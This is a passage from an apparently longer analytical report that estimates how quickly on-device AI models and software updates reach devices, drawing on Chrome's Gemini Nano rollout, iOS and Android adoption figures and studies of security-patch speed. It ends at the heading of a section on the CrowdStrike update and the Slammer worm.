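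These few machines belong to technology writers and are not enough to estimate what percentage of desktop copies of Chrome have the model, but they show that some don't.

### How many computers have it

Google has not published how many computers have downloaded the model. The closest figure comes from two of its engineers, Chen and Iyengar (2025), in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*. They call Chrome the widest-reaching deployment of Gemini Nano, and write that the software running Google's on-device models in Chrome, on Chromebooks and on Pixel watches reaches "hundreds of millions of devices". That figure covers all three products and could include computers that can run the model but have never downloaded it.

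Hanff calculated carbon emissions for 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion devices, which he offered as illustrations for readers to choose from. He reasoned that the hardware test excludes only the cheapest computers, that Chrome has between 3.45 and 3.83 billion users, and that none of the three figures is implausibly large for a feature that is on by default. The figures are about 3, 15 and 30 percent of Chrome's users. Later in the same article he calls 500 million his "mid-band estimate", but it is only the middle of three round figures and isn't based on a measurement. Engadget repeated that number.

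The percentages also have the wrong base. Google delivers this model only to desktop and laptop computers, but most of Chrome's billions of users have a phone, and many have no other device. If we assume, in round numbers, that 1.5 billion personal computers are in use and two-thirds of them have Chrome, the base is 1 billion computers. Hanff's highest figure would then require every one of them to pass the hardware test, have 20 GB free and receive the file, which the checks above contradict. His middle figure would require half of them, and his lowest a tenth.

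The previous section estimated that 180 to 270 million PCs have a recent NPU or gaming card that could run a 4 GB model, which suggests the lower part of his range. Older machines with enough graphics memory would raise the total, while full disks and Google's selection of devices would lower it. Between 100 and 300 million copies seems more likely than 500 million, but the evidence is too thin to rule out a smaller or larger number.

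Whatever the total, it built up over a long period. Gemini Nano has been available in Chrome since 2024, and the file has been about 4 GB throughout, as Google confirmed to Ars Technica. Some computers may have had it for two years, while others only received it in May 2026. Ars Technica's *Chrome's 4GB AI model isn't new* (2026) therefore concluded that Google had explained its practice badly but had not changed it.

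### The dispute over consent

Hanff objects that Google stored 4 GB on people's computers without asking. The European Union's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. He argues that this exception does not apply because Chrome works without the model. He also alleges breaches of EU data protection law, partly because Chrome examines the hardware to decide who gets the file. He presents these claims as his professional opinion.

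Google replied that it has offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model supports scam detection and tools for web developers without sending the user's data to the cloud. It said Chrome removes the model when a computer is low on resources. Since February 2026 Google has also been rolling out a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads. Hanff's article had said that home users could stop the downloads only by using Chrome's experimental options or tools meant for companies, or by uninstalling the browser. Engadget noted that he appears to have missed the new setting.

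9to5Google found the setting on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook running the same version of Chrome, and heise could not find it on its test systems. Hanff replied on That Privacy Guy that a way to opt out is not enough because the law requires people to opt in. He also pointed to his profile's records, in which the same switch controlled both the background download and the display of the on-device AI settings. On that evidence, an owner would not see the setting until the download was already permitted.

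Hanff later reported on That Privacy Guy that the words "without sending your data to Google servers" had disappeared from the setting's description. He suggested that the claim had been wrong, that Google planned to change how the model works, or that its lawyers were being cautious. He had no evidence for which explanation was right.

Google is right that a working off switch exists, but, as Hanff says, many people received the file before they knew there was anything to switch off. The default affects the speed of spread more than the switch does. Few people look for a setting that controls a file they have never heard of, so an opt-out barely reduces the number of computers the model can reach. Hanff wants Chrome to ask first, or to wait until someone uses a feature that needs the model. Either rule would make delivery depend on each owner's decision, so the model would reach fewer computers.

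### How much the delivered model is used

Google has not published usage figures either, and many copies of the model may get little use. The local model helps with writing, page summaries, tab organisation and scam warnings. Hanff found several of these features in right-click menus that he expects most people never to open. Chrome's most prominent AI feature, a button labelled "AI Mode" in the address bar, sends its queries to Google's servers instead of using the local model. According to Google's help page, quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*, some of Chrome's other AI features also run without the local model.

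Scam detection is an exception because it runs in the background without a request from the user. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* warns that any website with a secure connection can also run the model, with no consent prompt, no sign to the user that it is running and no limit on how often. With Gemini Nano this is mainly a nuisance and a drain on the battery. If Chrome delivered a far more capable model under the same rules, a web page could run it as soon as someone opened the page, even if the device's owner didn't know the model existed.

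### A ready-made channel and its speed

Google could send out a better model of about the same size through Chrome's existing update system. It releases new versions of Gemini Nano regularly, and Chrome checks for them when the browser starts. Each update is a complete new download, because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would be slow. The old model keeps working until the new one is ready, and Chrome then switches over without a restart. Chrome also waives the initial disk-space requirement if a model is already installed. Computers that already have Gemini Nano would therefore probably be among the first to receive its successor.

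How fast the model would spread depends mostly on Google. The variations server lets Google turn on the background download for some users and not others. Google could also include weaker computers without releasing a new version of Chrome, because the browser's public source code defines the minimum graphics memory as a parameter that an experiment can change (Chromium, 2023). Google already runs similar experiments on the model's software. In March 2026, it was testing, on a share of users' computers, a new program for running the model, according to *Chrome Begins Live Testing of Its On-Device AI Engine* (Venkat, 2026).

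Google has also considered a slower rollout. In June 2026 its engineers were reviewing a change under which the background download could wait for a "high-engagement signal", according to Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model*. Windows Report took this to mean that Chrome would wait to see whether a person uses its AI features. The change would leave the existing, unconditional download in the code, so Google could still use it.

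Google therefore partly controls both the ceiling and the daily rate k in the formula for pushed delivery. It chose cautious settings for its two-year rollout of Gemini Nano, and the same channel could deliver a new model much faster. If Google turned on the download for all eligible computers at once, the main delays would be waiting for people to open Chrome and transferring the data, which also depends on network capacity. Chrome's security updates are a better guide to the first delay than the Nano rollout, because Google has a reason to send them quickly.

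## iPhone system updates

Google has not published how quickly Gemini Nano spread, but several organisations track how quickly iPhones get the new version of iOS, their operating system, that Apple releases every September. Each release is a download of several gigabytes that goes to hundreds of millions of devices, and it is the best-measured case of a large file spreading at that scale.

### How long iOS 27 took to reach half of devices

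Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026. TelemetryDeck, which supplies usage statistics to app developers, counts the iPhones and iPads that run each version. Its *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026) puts iOS 27's share at about 3 percent before the release, when only testers had it, and 36.4 percent at the end of October.

*iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci* (Vaculík, 2026), an article on a Czech technology site, gives the next figure, 60.7 percent, from TelemetryDeck data fetched on 3 December. The data were probably a few days older. The site's earlier article, *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27* (Vaculík, 2026), gives 16.3 percent from data fetched on 30 October, but that was TelemetryDeck's figure for the end of September. The table therefore treats 60.7 percent as the figure for the end of November, and compares iOS 27 with iOS 26, which was released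 on 15 September 2025.

| | iOS 27, 2026 | iOS 26, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of September | 16.3% | 29% |
| End of October | 36.4% | – |
| End of November | 60.7% | 40.5% |
| End of December | – | 55% |

If the share of iOS 27 grew by the same amount every day in November, the date on which it passed 50 percent follows in three steps:

- It grew by 60.7 − 36.4 = 24.3 percentage points in 30 days, or 0.81 points a day.
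- On 31 October it was 50 − 36.4 = 13.6 points short of half.
- Covering that distance took 13.6 ÷ 0.81 = 17 days.

That puts the date at 17 November, about nine weeks (64 days) after the release. If the 60.7 percent figure does describe 3 December, the date is a day or two later. The same method puts iOS 26 at half around 20 December 2025, almost 14 weeks after its release.

Another TelemetryDeck chart, *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), suggests a slightly earlier date. It lists iOS 27.0 at 31.9 percent and iOS 27.2 at 8.4 percent at the end of October, for a total of 40.3 percent. That is about four points more than in the other chart, perhaps because this one counts by week. Starting from 40.3 percent, iOS 27 would have passed 50 percent on about 14 November.

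Half here means half of the devices that TelemetryDeck counts, including some that cannot run iOS 27. According to MacRumors' *Apple Announces iOS 27 Release Date* (2026), iOS 27 runs on the same iPhones as iOS 26, the iPhone 11 and newer, so an iPhone that can't run it must have iOS 18 or older. Only 7.1 percent of devices did in Vaculík's December figures, and leaving all of them out would make the date about four days earlier.

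The App Store had more than 850 million users in an average week of 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. If TelemetryDeck's adoption shares held for 850 million devices, iOS 27 reached 100 million of them within about 11 days and 500 million after about 75. The simple curve in the worked example took 1.7 and 15.2 days to reach those numbers.

With a ceiling of 85 percent, the daily rate k for iOS 27 was about 1.1 percent in September and October and 2.3 percent in November, compared with 10 percent in that example. Because the rate roughly doubled, a single value of k doesn't describe this rollout.

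### Apple's own figures

Apple publishes the share of iPhones running each iOS version only a few times per release, usually in winter and in June. *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (Miller, 2026) lists the winter figures with the number of days since each release. The June figures come from MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026).

| Version and date of count | Days after release | All iPhones | iPhones from the last four years |
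|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 17, February 2024 | 139 | 66% | 76% |
| iOS 18, January 2025 | 127 | 68% | 76% |
| iOS 26, February 2026 | 150 | 66% | 74% |
| iOS 18, June 2025 | 262 | 82% | 88% |
| iOS 26, June 2026 | 265 | 79% | 86% |

iOS 26 probably spread more slowly than iOS 18. Daring Fireball's *Apple Releases iOS 26 Adoption Rates* (2026) concluded from the winter figures that iOS 26 was spreading at much the same pace as its predecessors. But Apple took the iOS 26 count about three weeks later after release than the iOS 18 count, as Pixel Envy's *Apple Updates Its Own iOS Version Figures* (2026) points out. Between February and June, iOS 26 gained about 0.11 points a day. Subtracting 23 days of growth at that rate leaves 63 percent, five points behind iOS 18 at the same age. The true gap was probably wider, since iOS 26 was spreading faster than that in January.

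Apple and TelemetryDeck count different devices. Apple's figures cover every iPhone that "transacted" on the App Store on one day. Pixel Envy notes that Apple doesn't define the word, so it's unclear whether a phone that only updated its apps counts. Either way, the figures exclude phones that have been switched off for months. TelemetryDeck's sample comes from more than 10,000 apps with over 10 million monthly users. TelemetryDeck (2026) warns that most of these apps are American or European, and that they tend to come from small developers whose users are more technically minded than average.

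Such people probably update sooner. iOS 26 peaked at 86.5 percent in TelemetryDeck's data, while Apple's June figures were 79 percent of iPhones and 68 percent of iPads. If TelemetryDeck's shares for iOS 27 are five points too high, iOS 27 passed 50 percent about six days later than calculated above. The nine-week estimate is therefore accurate to within about a week.

Other counts can be badly wrong. In January 2026 the web analytics company StatCounter estimated that only 15 percent of iPhones were running iOS 26, and several news sites reported that owners were rejecting it. Daring Fireball's *The iOS 26 Adoption Rate Is Not Bizarrely Low* (2026) traced the error to a change in the iPhone's browser, Safari. Safari used to report the phone's iOS version to websites, but from iOS 26 onwards it always reports iOS 18.6 or a similar old version, so StatCounter was counting most updated phones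 as old ones. StatCounter's chief executive acknowledged the mistake. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, put iOS 26 at 50 percent that month, compared with 72 percent for iOS 18 a year earlier.

### Prompts and waves of automatic installation

Apple largely decides how fast a new version spreads. In 2022 an iPhone owner with automatic updates turned on asked Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, why his phone had not installed iOS 15.4 two weeks after its release. Federighi replied that Apple first offers an update to people who look for it in Settings, collects their feedback, and starts sending the update to phones with automatic updates turned on one to four weeks later (MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi Explains Why iOS Auto-Updates Often Arrive Several Weeks Late*, 2022).

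Apple usually waits longer before automatically installing the big September releases, about two months according to Gruber. He says most owners accept automatic updates when they set up the phone and get a new version only when the phone installs it by itself. Automatic updates to iOS 26 began about two weeks later than usual, and another wave began in mid-January.

*Considerations for New iOS Versions* (Smith, 2025) shows these waves in the iOS versions people had when they first downloaded Widgetsmith, David Smith's popular app. The share with iOS 18 peaked at about 60 percent on its launch weekend, fell back to 40 percent and rose slowly until the end of November, when it jumped to about 80 percent as Apple turned on automatic updates for most phones. The early peak overstates adoption, because people who install a new system on its first weekend also tend to try new apps, but the November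 jump is harder to explain by owners' behavior.

Before the waves of automatic updates begin, Apple also chooses which iOS version to recommend in Settings. It first lists the new version under "Also Available", below an update to the old one. Apple moved iOS 27 to the main position on 8 October 2026, 24 days after its release (MacRumors' *Apple Now Pushing iPhone Users Still on iOS 26*, 2026). With iOS 26, it waited 78 days, until 2 December 2025 (MacRumors' *Apple Pushes iPhone Users Still on iOS 18 to Upgrade*, 2025).

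This difference explains much of the first table. After two weeks, iOS 26 had reached 29 percent and iOS 27 had reached 16 percent, but over the next two months iOS 26 gained 11.5 points while iOS 27 gained 44. A fault also slowed the uptake of iOS 27 on its first day. Some people who chose to upgrade were offered iOS 26.7 instead, according to iClarified's *iOS 27 Upgrade Bug Shows iOS 26.7 Instead* (2026).

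Dislike of Liquid Glass, the new translucent design in iOS 26, was probably not the main reason the update spread slowly, though many commentators thought it was. Some people did dislike the design, and iOS 27 has a slider that makes it fully opaque, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *iOS 27发布 苹果晒iOS 26升级率* (2026). But if dislike had been the main cause, it should have shown most clearly in the first two weeks, when only people who look for an update get it, and iOS 26 did better in those weeks than iOS 27. By June, adoption of iOS 26 was three points below that of iOS 18 a year earlier, and a fair guess is that the redesign lowered long-run adoption by at most that much. Persistent prompts may have hidden some of the reluctance. One MacRumors reader complained that a phone with automatic updates turned off still showed a daily prompt to install iOS 26, and that relatives had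 accepted by accident.

Smaller updates spread much faster. Apple released iOS 26.5 on 11 May 2026, and 20 days later it was on more than 47 percent of the devices TelemetryDeck counts. iOS 27 took three times as long to reach a similar share. TelemetryDeck observes that Apple seems to have pushed these updates harder since iOS 26.2. A new AI model shipped with such an update could reach hundreds of millions of phones within a month.

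Software can spread even faster when people want it. In September 2013, Apple released iOS 7, which had a new design. iPhones could not yet install system updates automatically, but sixteen hours later iOS 7 was on 29 percent of devices. Fortune (2013) estimated this at 100 million downloads of about 1.2 GB each, enough to show up in worldwide internet traffic. Five days after the release, Apple announced 200 million downloads. Elmer-DeWitt (2013), also in Fortune, estimated that there were roughly 350 million active devices, so more than half had probably downloaded the update by then. After 27 days, iOS 7 was on 71 percent of devices.

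iOS 7 reached half of devices in less than a week, while iOS 27 took nine weeks, even though networks had improved a great deal in between. The limit in 2026 was Apple's cautious rollout, which gives it time to find faults. But the first stage of that rollout is no longer small. At the end of September, when few phones had installed iOS 27 automatically, it was already on 16.3 percent of 850 million devices, or about 139 million.

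### The ceiling

TelemetryDeck finds that adoption of a new version usually levels off at about 85 percent after 12 months. Apple's figures help separate phones that can't install an update from phones that can but haven't. In June 2026, 14 percent of all iPhones still ran iOS 18 and 7 percent ran an older version, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026). Some of these phones were too old to run iOS 26.

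Among iPhones introduced in the previous four years, 11 percent had iOS 18 and 3 percent had an earlier version, though all of them can run iOS 26 (9to5Mac's *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18*, 2026). Some owners had turned off automatic updates or kept refusing the prompt, and others had too little free storage. Apple also makes it easy to stay on the previous version by continuing to fix its security flaws.

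Every iPhone that supports Apple Intelligence is recent enough to belong to this second group. The group's shares after nearly nine months, 86 and 88 percent, are therefore the best guide to the largest share of these iPhones that a model sent out by Apple could reach, and 85 to 90 percent is a reasonable range. The share was only about 75 percent after five months, so an estimate for the first few months should use a lower figure or a curve that is still rising.

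### When the model arrives separately

A phone with iOS 27 does not necessarily have Apple's newest AI model. Phones from the iPhone 11 to the standard iPhone 15 can run iOS 27 but not Apple Intelligence. On phones that support Apple Intelligence, the model files are a separate download, which may arrive later than the iOS update or only after the owner turns Apple Intelligence on.

Apple has deliberately released AI features separately from a system update before. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Apple Intelligence would miss the first release of iOS 18 and arrive a few weeks later, to give Apple more time to fix bugs. The main new feature of iOS 27 was Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant (Hall, 2026, in *iOS 27 now available*). Apple put some people who wanted Siri AI on a waiting list, and by November it was using the list only when demand was high.

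Some of the preparation for an update can also happen before its release. According to Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates*, iOS 26.6 reorganised the phone's search index to prepare it for iOS 27. A vendor could similarly send out a model file weeks ahead, then switch the model on everywhere on the same day. Anyone monitoring only the model's use would not detect it until it was already on most of the phones.

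In June 2026, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reported that Apple had developed a new generation of its Apple Foundation Models with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. Apple adapted them to run both on its devices and on its own servers. Other companies' apps can also use the on-device model. According to TelemetryDeck's list of iOS features, apps have had this access since iOS 26 and have been able to give the model images since iOS 27. If Apple replaced the model with a far more capable one, many apps that people already have could start using it immediately.

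Availability also depends on the country. Apple's new AI features were absent from mainland China when iOS 27 came out. Companies there need government approval before offering generative AI to the public, so an iPhone in Shanghai could have iOS 27 and a suitable chip and still not get the model. Estimating the model's reach from iOS 27's share of all iPhones would wrongly include these phones.

### Android and Google Play

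New versions of Android spread more slowly than new versions of iOS, and cheap Android phones may never get them. Google writes Android, but other companies make most Android phones. Each company adapts a new version to its own phones, adds its own software and tests the result, and mobile networks sometimes test it again.

At the end of October 2026, iOS 27 was on more than a third of devices, while Android 17 had not reached 1 percent, according to Vaculík. In June, about 54 percent of Android devices had Android 16, which had been out for a year. Another 11 percent had Android 15, 11 percent had Android 14 and about 24 percent had an older version (TechNave's *79% iPhone users are on iOS 26*, 2026). TechNave doesn't name the source of this Android estimate. iOS 26 was on 79 percent of iPhones at that time, less than nine months after its release.

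Google can deliver a model to phones without releasing a new version of Android, because it can send software through Google Play, its app store. Apps update this way without any work by the phone maker, and so does Google Play services, a collection of Google software that runs in the background on most Android phones. Since Android 10, released in 2019, Google has also been able to replace some parts of the operating system through Google Play. It keeps Gemini Nano in a system component called AICore, which can fetch a new model when Google releases one. The phone still needs enough memory and a version of Android that AICore supports. Most phones sold in mainland China come without Google Play, so their makers would have to deliver the model themselves.

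App makers have a similar route on the iPhone. Apps from the App Store update automatically by default, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* (2026), and they do so independently of iOS updates. Like a browser update, an app with several hundred million users could therefore deliver its own model to their phones well before a system update does. Apple would have to approve the app, and the model could work only inside it.

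## Security patches, from silent browser updates to manual installation

Apple can let a new version of iOS spread over two months because little goes wrong if an owner gets it late. Security patches are more urgent. Once a vendor publishes one, attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the security flaw it repairs, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Patches are also small, since even a complete browser is only a few percent of 4 GB. Because patches are urgent and small, the delivery method makes a large difference to how fast they spread.

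### Four browsers in 2009

Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, used Google's web server logs to measure how quickly people moved to new versions of four browsers. A browser sends its name and version number to every website it visits. They counted each browser once a day, using a Google cookie to remove repeat visits, and calculated the share of that day's users who had the newest version. They compared only small updates within one major version, because people hesitate more over big changes. Internet Explorer reported only its major version, so they excluded it.

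| Browser version | What an update involved | Share of daily users after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 1.0.154.48 | Silent download and installation | 97% |
| Firefox 3.0.8 | Automatic download, one click to install | 85% |
| Safari 3.1.1 | A prompt from Apple's system updater | 53% |
| Safari 3.2.1 | The same, but only on recent versions of Mac OS X | 33% |
| Opera 9.63 | A fresh installation by hand | 24% |

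Chrome checked for updates every five hours, even when it was closed, and its users could not turn this off. The new version took effect the next time the browser started. Opera checked once a week and sent the user to a download page. Installing the update then took about ten decisions, such as accepting the licence and choosing a folder.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since different people choose different browsers. Duebendorfer also worked for Google, whose browser ranked first. But the two Safari versions had the same updater and mostly the same users. When Apple began to require a recent operating system, the share of users who had updated after three weeks fell by 20 percentage points, so a strict eligibility rule can slow an update as much as a clumsy installer does.

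The time to half for Chrome follows from the simple curve, F(t) = 1 − e<sup>−kt</sup>, if every copy eventually updates and has the same chance of doing so each day:

- After 21 days, 3 percent of users still had an older version, so e<sup>−21k</sup> = 0.03.
- The daily rate is k = −ln(0.03) ÷ 21 = 0.167.
- The time to half is ln(2) ÷ 0.167 = 4.2 days.

If 2 percent of copies could never update, the ceiling would be 98 percent and the time to half would be 3.3 days. "About four days" is therefore a fair summary of the time to half, and k is roughly 17 percent a day, compared with 1 to 2 percent for iOS 27.

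Applying the same calculation to Firefox gives 7.7 days, which is almost certainly wrong. Firefox was ahead of Chrome for the first five days after a release, so it probably reached half of its users sooner than Chrome did. Duebendorfer and Frei think many people updated at once because Firefox checked for updates often and showed a conspicuous prompt. Others kept declining the update, and adoption levelled off at about 85 percent. A single measurement on day 21 gives a reliable time to half only if the level at which adoption stops rising is known.

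Google also controlled how fast Chrome updates spread. When a copy of the browser asked for updates, the server offered the new version with a probability that Google set for each release. The four days therefore reflect Google's choices as well as people's habits. Microsoft's system was faster. Gkantsidis and colleagues analysed requests from 300 million users of Windows Update and found that 80 percent, or 240 million, received a patch within 24 hours (summarised in Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015, *The Attack of the Clones*). On the simple curve, half of the 300 million would have had it after about 10 hours. These figures leave out computers whose owners had turned automatic updates off, and they count patches received, whether or not the computer had restarted to apply them.

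### Chrome and Firefox in 2026

Google still releases Chrome security updates gradually. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), a June release note, lists 28 security fixes, including critical ones, that will roll out "over the coming days/weeks". Google may withhold details of the flaws until a majority of users have the fix, so it evidently doesn't expect to reach half of them within hours. Major versions start more slowly. Google (2026) released Chrome 148 first to "a small percentage of users".

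Waiting for users to restart the browser has become a large part of the delay in patching Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (July 2026) reports that it takes one to two days to assess and fix a flaw, then test and release the patch, and that the wait for a restart can add significantly to the risk. Since version 150, Chrome on a Mac has restarted itself if an update is ready and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

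With AI tools finding flaws, Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google is testing two security releases a week, and in September it cut the interval between major versions from four weeks to two (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*).

Google's posts give release schedules but no adoption curve. If Chrome still spread at its 2009 rate, about 90 percent of users would have a version after two weeks, when the next one came out. A security release replaced after three and a half days would reach only 44 percent, and many people would go straight to a later version. A patch's spread is therefore better measured by the share of users who have that version or any newer one.

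### Ten programs on 8.4 million computers

Nappa and colleagues examined which programs were installed on 8.4 million Windows computers between 2008 and 2012, whereas server logs only record browsers that people are using. The data came from users of Symantec's antivirus software who had agreed to share reports. They followed 1,593 vulnerabilities (security flaws) in ten popular programs and measured how long the patched version took to replace the vulnerable one.

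The median time to patch half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days. It varied greatly between programs.

| Program | Versions with automatic updates | Median days to patch half |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 100% | 15 |
| Thunderbird | 3% | 27 |
| Firefox | 3% | 36 |
| Word | 37% | 79 |
| Safari | 0% | 123 |
| Adobe Reader | 12% | 188 |
| Opera | 33% | 228 |
| Flash Player | 15% | 247 |
| QuickTime | 0% | 268 |

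None of the flaws in the tenth program, the network analysis tool Wireshark, reached the halfway point in patching. The table understates the times for some other programs because its medians leave out flaws that had not reached that point by the end of the study, including 41 percent of Flash Player's flaws.

Chrome came first again, but automation doesn't fully explain the ranking. Thunderbird and Firefox came second and third even though nearly all their versions needed the user's consent to update, probably because people open an email program or a browser every day and see the prompt. Comparing versions of the same program isolates the effect of automation better. Half of the vulnerable copies of Adobe Reader had the patch after 62 days with silent updates and 97 days with manual ones, compared with 20 and 26 days for Firefox. The silent versions were also the newest, so their age may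 explain some of the difference.

A strong personal reason to update also helped, but patching still took weeks. Nappa and colleagues identified 369 computers with tools that security analysts use, and patches took a median of 18 days to reach half of them.

Attackers usually had an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, before most vulnerable computers were patched. Nappa and colleagues could date the first known exploit for 54 of the vulnerabilities, and the median share of vulnerable computers patched by that date was at most 14 percent. The true share was probably lower, because databases often record an exploit some time after attackers start using it. If a capable model helped attackers find flaws, slow patching would likewise limit how well patches protect computers.

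Duebendorfer and Frei found the new version of Chrome on 97 percent of active users' browsers after 21 days, while Nappa and colleagues found that Chrome took 246 days to patch 90 percent of vulnerable computers. The main reason for the difference is that the second study included copies that people had installed but seldom opened. That study counted a patch as soon as it was installed, without waiting for a restart, but this should have made Chrome look faster. If Chrome downloads a model while it is running, the 21-day figure is the better guide for computers in daily use, and the 246-day figure is closer for the rest.

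### Why duplicate copies keep a computer vulnerable

Updating a program doesn't protect a computer that holds a second, older copy of the same code. A printer driver might install an old version of Adobe Reader so the owner can read the manual. New generations of Reader went into a new folder and left the old version in place. Programs also share components. Adobe Air, which runs web applications on the desktop, contained its own copy of the Flash code, and about half of the computers with the Flash browser plug-in also had Adobe Air.

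When a computer has more than one copy of the same code, an attacker can choose which copy to attack. Nappa and colleagues describe a computer with an up-to-date Flash plug-in and an old copy of Adobe Air. The attacker sends a video file that Windows opens with a player built on Adobe Air, and the file exploits the old Flash code inside Adobe Air. The owner may never have opened Adobe Air on purpose, and believes that Flash is up to date.

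Vendors make this worse by patching shared code at different times. Eighty of the vulnerabilities affected code in two programs, and the two patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days. Attackers can use the first patch to learn how to exploit the other program. For one Flash flaw that attackers were already using in April 2011, Adobe patched Flash Player three days after disclosure and Reader after nine. The Reader patch reached half of vulnerable computers in 152 days. The Flash Player patch, though released earlier, had not reached half by the end of the study.

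### Companies and public bodies from 2022 to 2025

Organisations employ staff to install patches, but still leave most of their urgent flaws open for at least a week. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) analyses more than one billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record follows one flaw on one machine. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists all of these flaws as ones that attackers have already used.

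In 2025, 63 percent of critical cases were still open seven days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 56 percent in 2022. The share fell to 33 percent after about three weeks and to 12 percent after 90 days. If cases closed at a constant rate between day 7 and day 21, half were closed by about day 12.

Qualys, which sells software that finds and patches vulnerabilities, concludes that organisations need this kind of automation. Its evidence that the problem is getting worse is weaker than the headline suggests. In an appendix, Qualys divides the same data into years that run from November to October. The share of cases still open after seven days was 62, 71, 60 and 68 percent in successive years, with no steady trend. Measured from the day an organisation's scanner first found the flaw, the share stayed between 58 and 64 percent. The number of cases grew more than sevenfold over this period,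 so holding the share steady took much more work.

A much safer conclusion is that about 60 percent of cases remain open after a week, year after year. That figure is still too high for this report's purpose, because it mixes laptops with servers and network equipment. Qualys looked more closely at 52 flaws and found that the median time to patch ordinary user devices was consistently under 14 days, because organisations have automatic tools for them. Infrastructure often took months, and one flaw in Cisco's network equipment had a median of 232 days.

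### The long tail

All these curves flatten more than they would if the same share of the remaining cases were patched each day. At that constant rate, if half of installed Chrome copies have a patch after 15 days, 90 percent should have it after 50 days and 95 percent after 65. Nappa and colleagues measured 246 and 447 days. In Qualys's data, organisations closed about 4 percent of the remaining cases each day for the first three weeks, then 1.5 percent a day until day 90. Progress almost stopped towards the end of the first year. In the most recent period, 9.7 percent of cases were still open after 280 days and 9.0 percent after 364.

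The rate falls because the computers that update easily do so first. Suppose 80 percent of computers update at a rate of 30 percent a day and the other 20 percent at 1 percent a day. The patch reaches half of all computers in 3.2 days but takes 69 days to reach 90 percent, because nearly all the computers still unpatched by then are in the slow group. A forecast based only on the first week would predict 90 percent far too early.

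Some people are slow to update because they rarely restart the browser. In 2009 Chrome gave no sign that an update was waiting, and some people kept it open for more than three weeks. Chrome now displays a message, but restarting still interrupts whatever the person is doing.

In companies, testing adds to the delay. An update can break a program that the business depends on, so some IT departments switch off automatic updates and install new versions by hand after testing them. Google's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* advises against this and recommends that a group of employees use the test version of Chrome to find problems early. Google also offers a slower release channel for organisations that can't keep up with a new version every two weeks. For servers, staff may have to wait for an agreed time to take the system offline.

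Other machines have nobody looking after them. Qualys mentions forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that employees use without telling the IT department. Internet cafés and test laboratories often restore a saved copy of the system at each restart, which brings back the old browser.

Old systems may be unable to take the update at all. *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) describes the computers of Firefox users, who number about 200 million a month across all devices. In July 2026, 31 percent of Firefox's desktop users had Windows 10, which Microsoft stopped regularly supporting in October 2025, and 6 percent had an even older version of Windows. Firefox can keep updating on an operating system that no longer gets routine patches, so these people may have an up-to-date browser on a vulnerable operating system.

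### What carries over to a 4 GB model

Silent delivery should help a model spread quickly too, because it doesn't depend on owners caring about the update. Chrome updates took about 4 days to reach half of active users and 15 to reach half of installed copies, and a model sent out as eagerly as a patch could plausibly fall in that range. Windows Update shows that a determined vendor can be faster. A vendor can also send a file to everyone at once, as CrowdStrike did with a faulty update in 2024.

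It is less certain that the vendor would want to. Delaying a model only makes people wait for a feature, whereas a late patch leaves them open to attack. Competition could still give the vendor a reason to hurry. A company with a far more capable model than its rivals might decide that it was losing customers with each week of delay.

Size also makes a model harder to deliver than a patch. Chrome's storage and connection requirements for Gemini Nano would exclude some computers that receive every Chrome patch. The download also takes longer, so a laptop used for ten minutes a day might need several days to finish it.

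Some causes of late or missed patches matter less for a model. Chrome can switch to a new version of Gemini Nano without restarting. Many of the oldest machines are also ineligible because they have too little memory. About 11 percent of Firefox's desktop users, for example, have only 4 GB, which is not enough to run a 4 GB model. The share of eligible devices that never receives the file should therefore be smaller than the share of all computers that never receives a patch.

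Company computers would probably get a small language model more slowly than Qualys's patching figures suggest. An IT department that takes two weeks to install an urgent patch has no security reason to install a language model, and may have good reasons to block one until it has checked what the model does with company data. Such blocks would slow the model's spread and reduce the number of computers that ever get it.

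The results for manual updates are the least applicable to the spread of an AI model. Only 24 percent of Opera's users had installed its update after three weeks, but a security patch offers users nothing they can see. A much more capable model would give people something to use, and many might seek it out.

A browser, an office program and a game on the same computer might each install their own copy of the same model. If the developer later found a dangerous fault in the model and replaced only the browser's copy, the faulty copies in the other two programs would still run.

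## Two spreads measured in minutes: the CrowdStrike update and the Slammer worm

Windows Update, the fastest of the ordinary patching systems, took about 10 hours to reach half of its computers. Two tiny files spread much faster. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to millions of Windows computers in just over an hour, and in January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes. A 4 GB model could not have spread at either speed because it is too large, but a file as small as those two could switch on a model already on a device.

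### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

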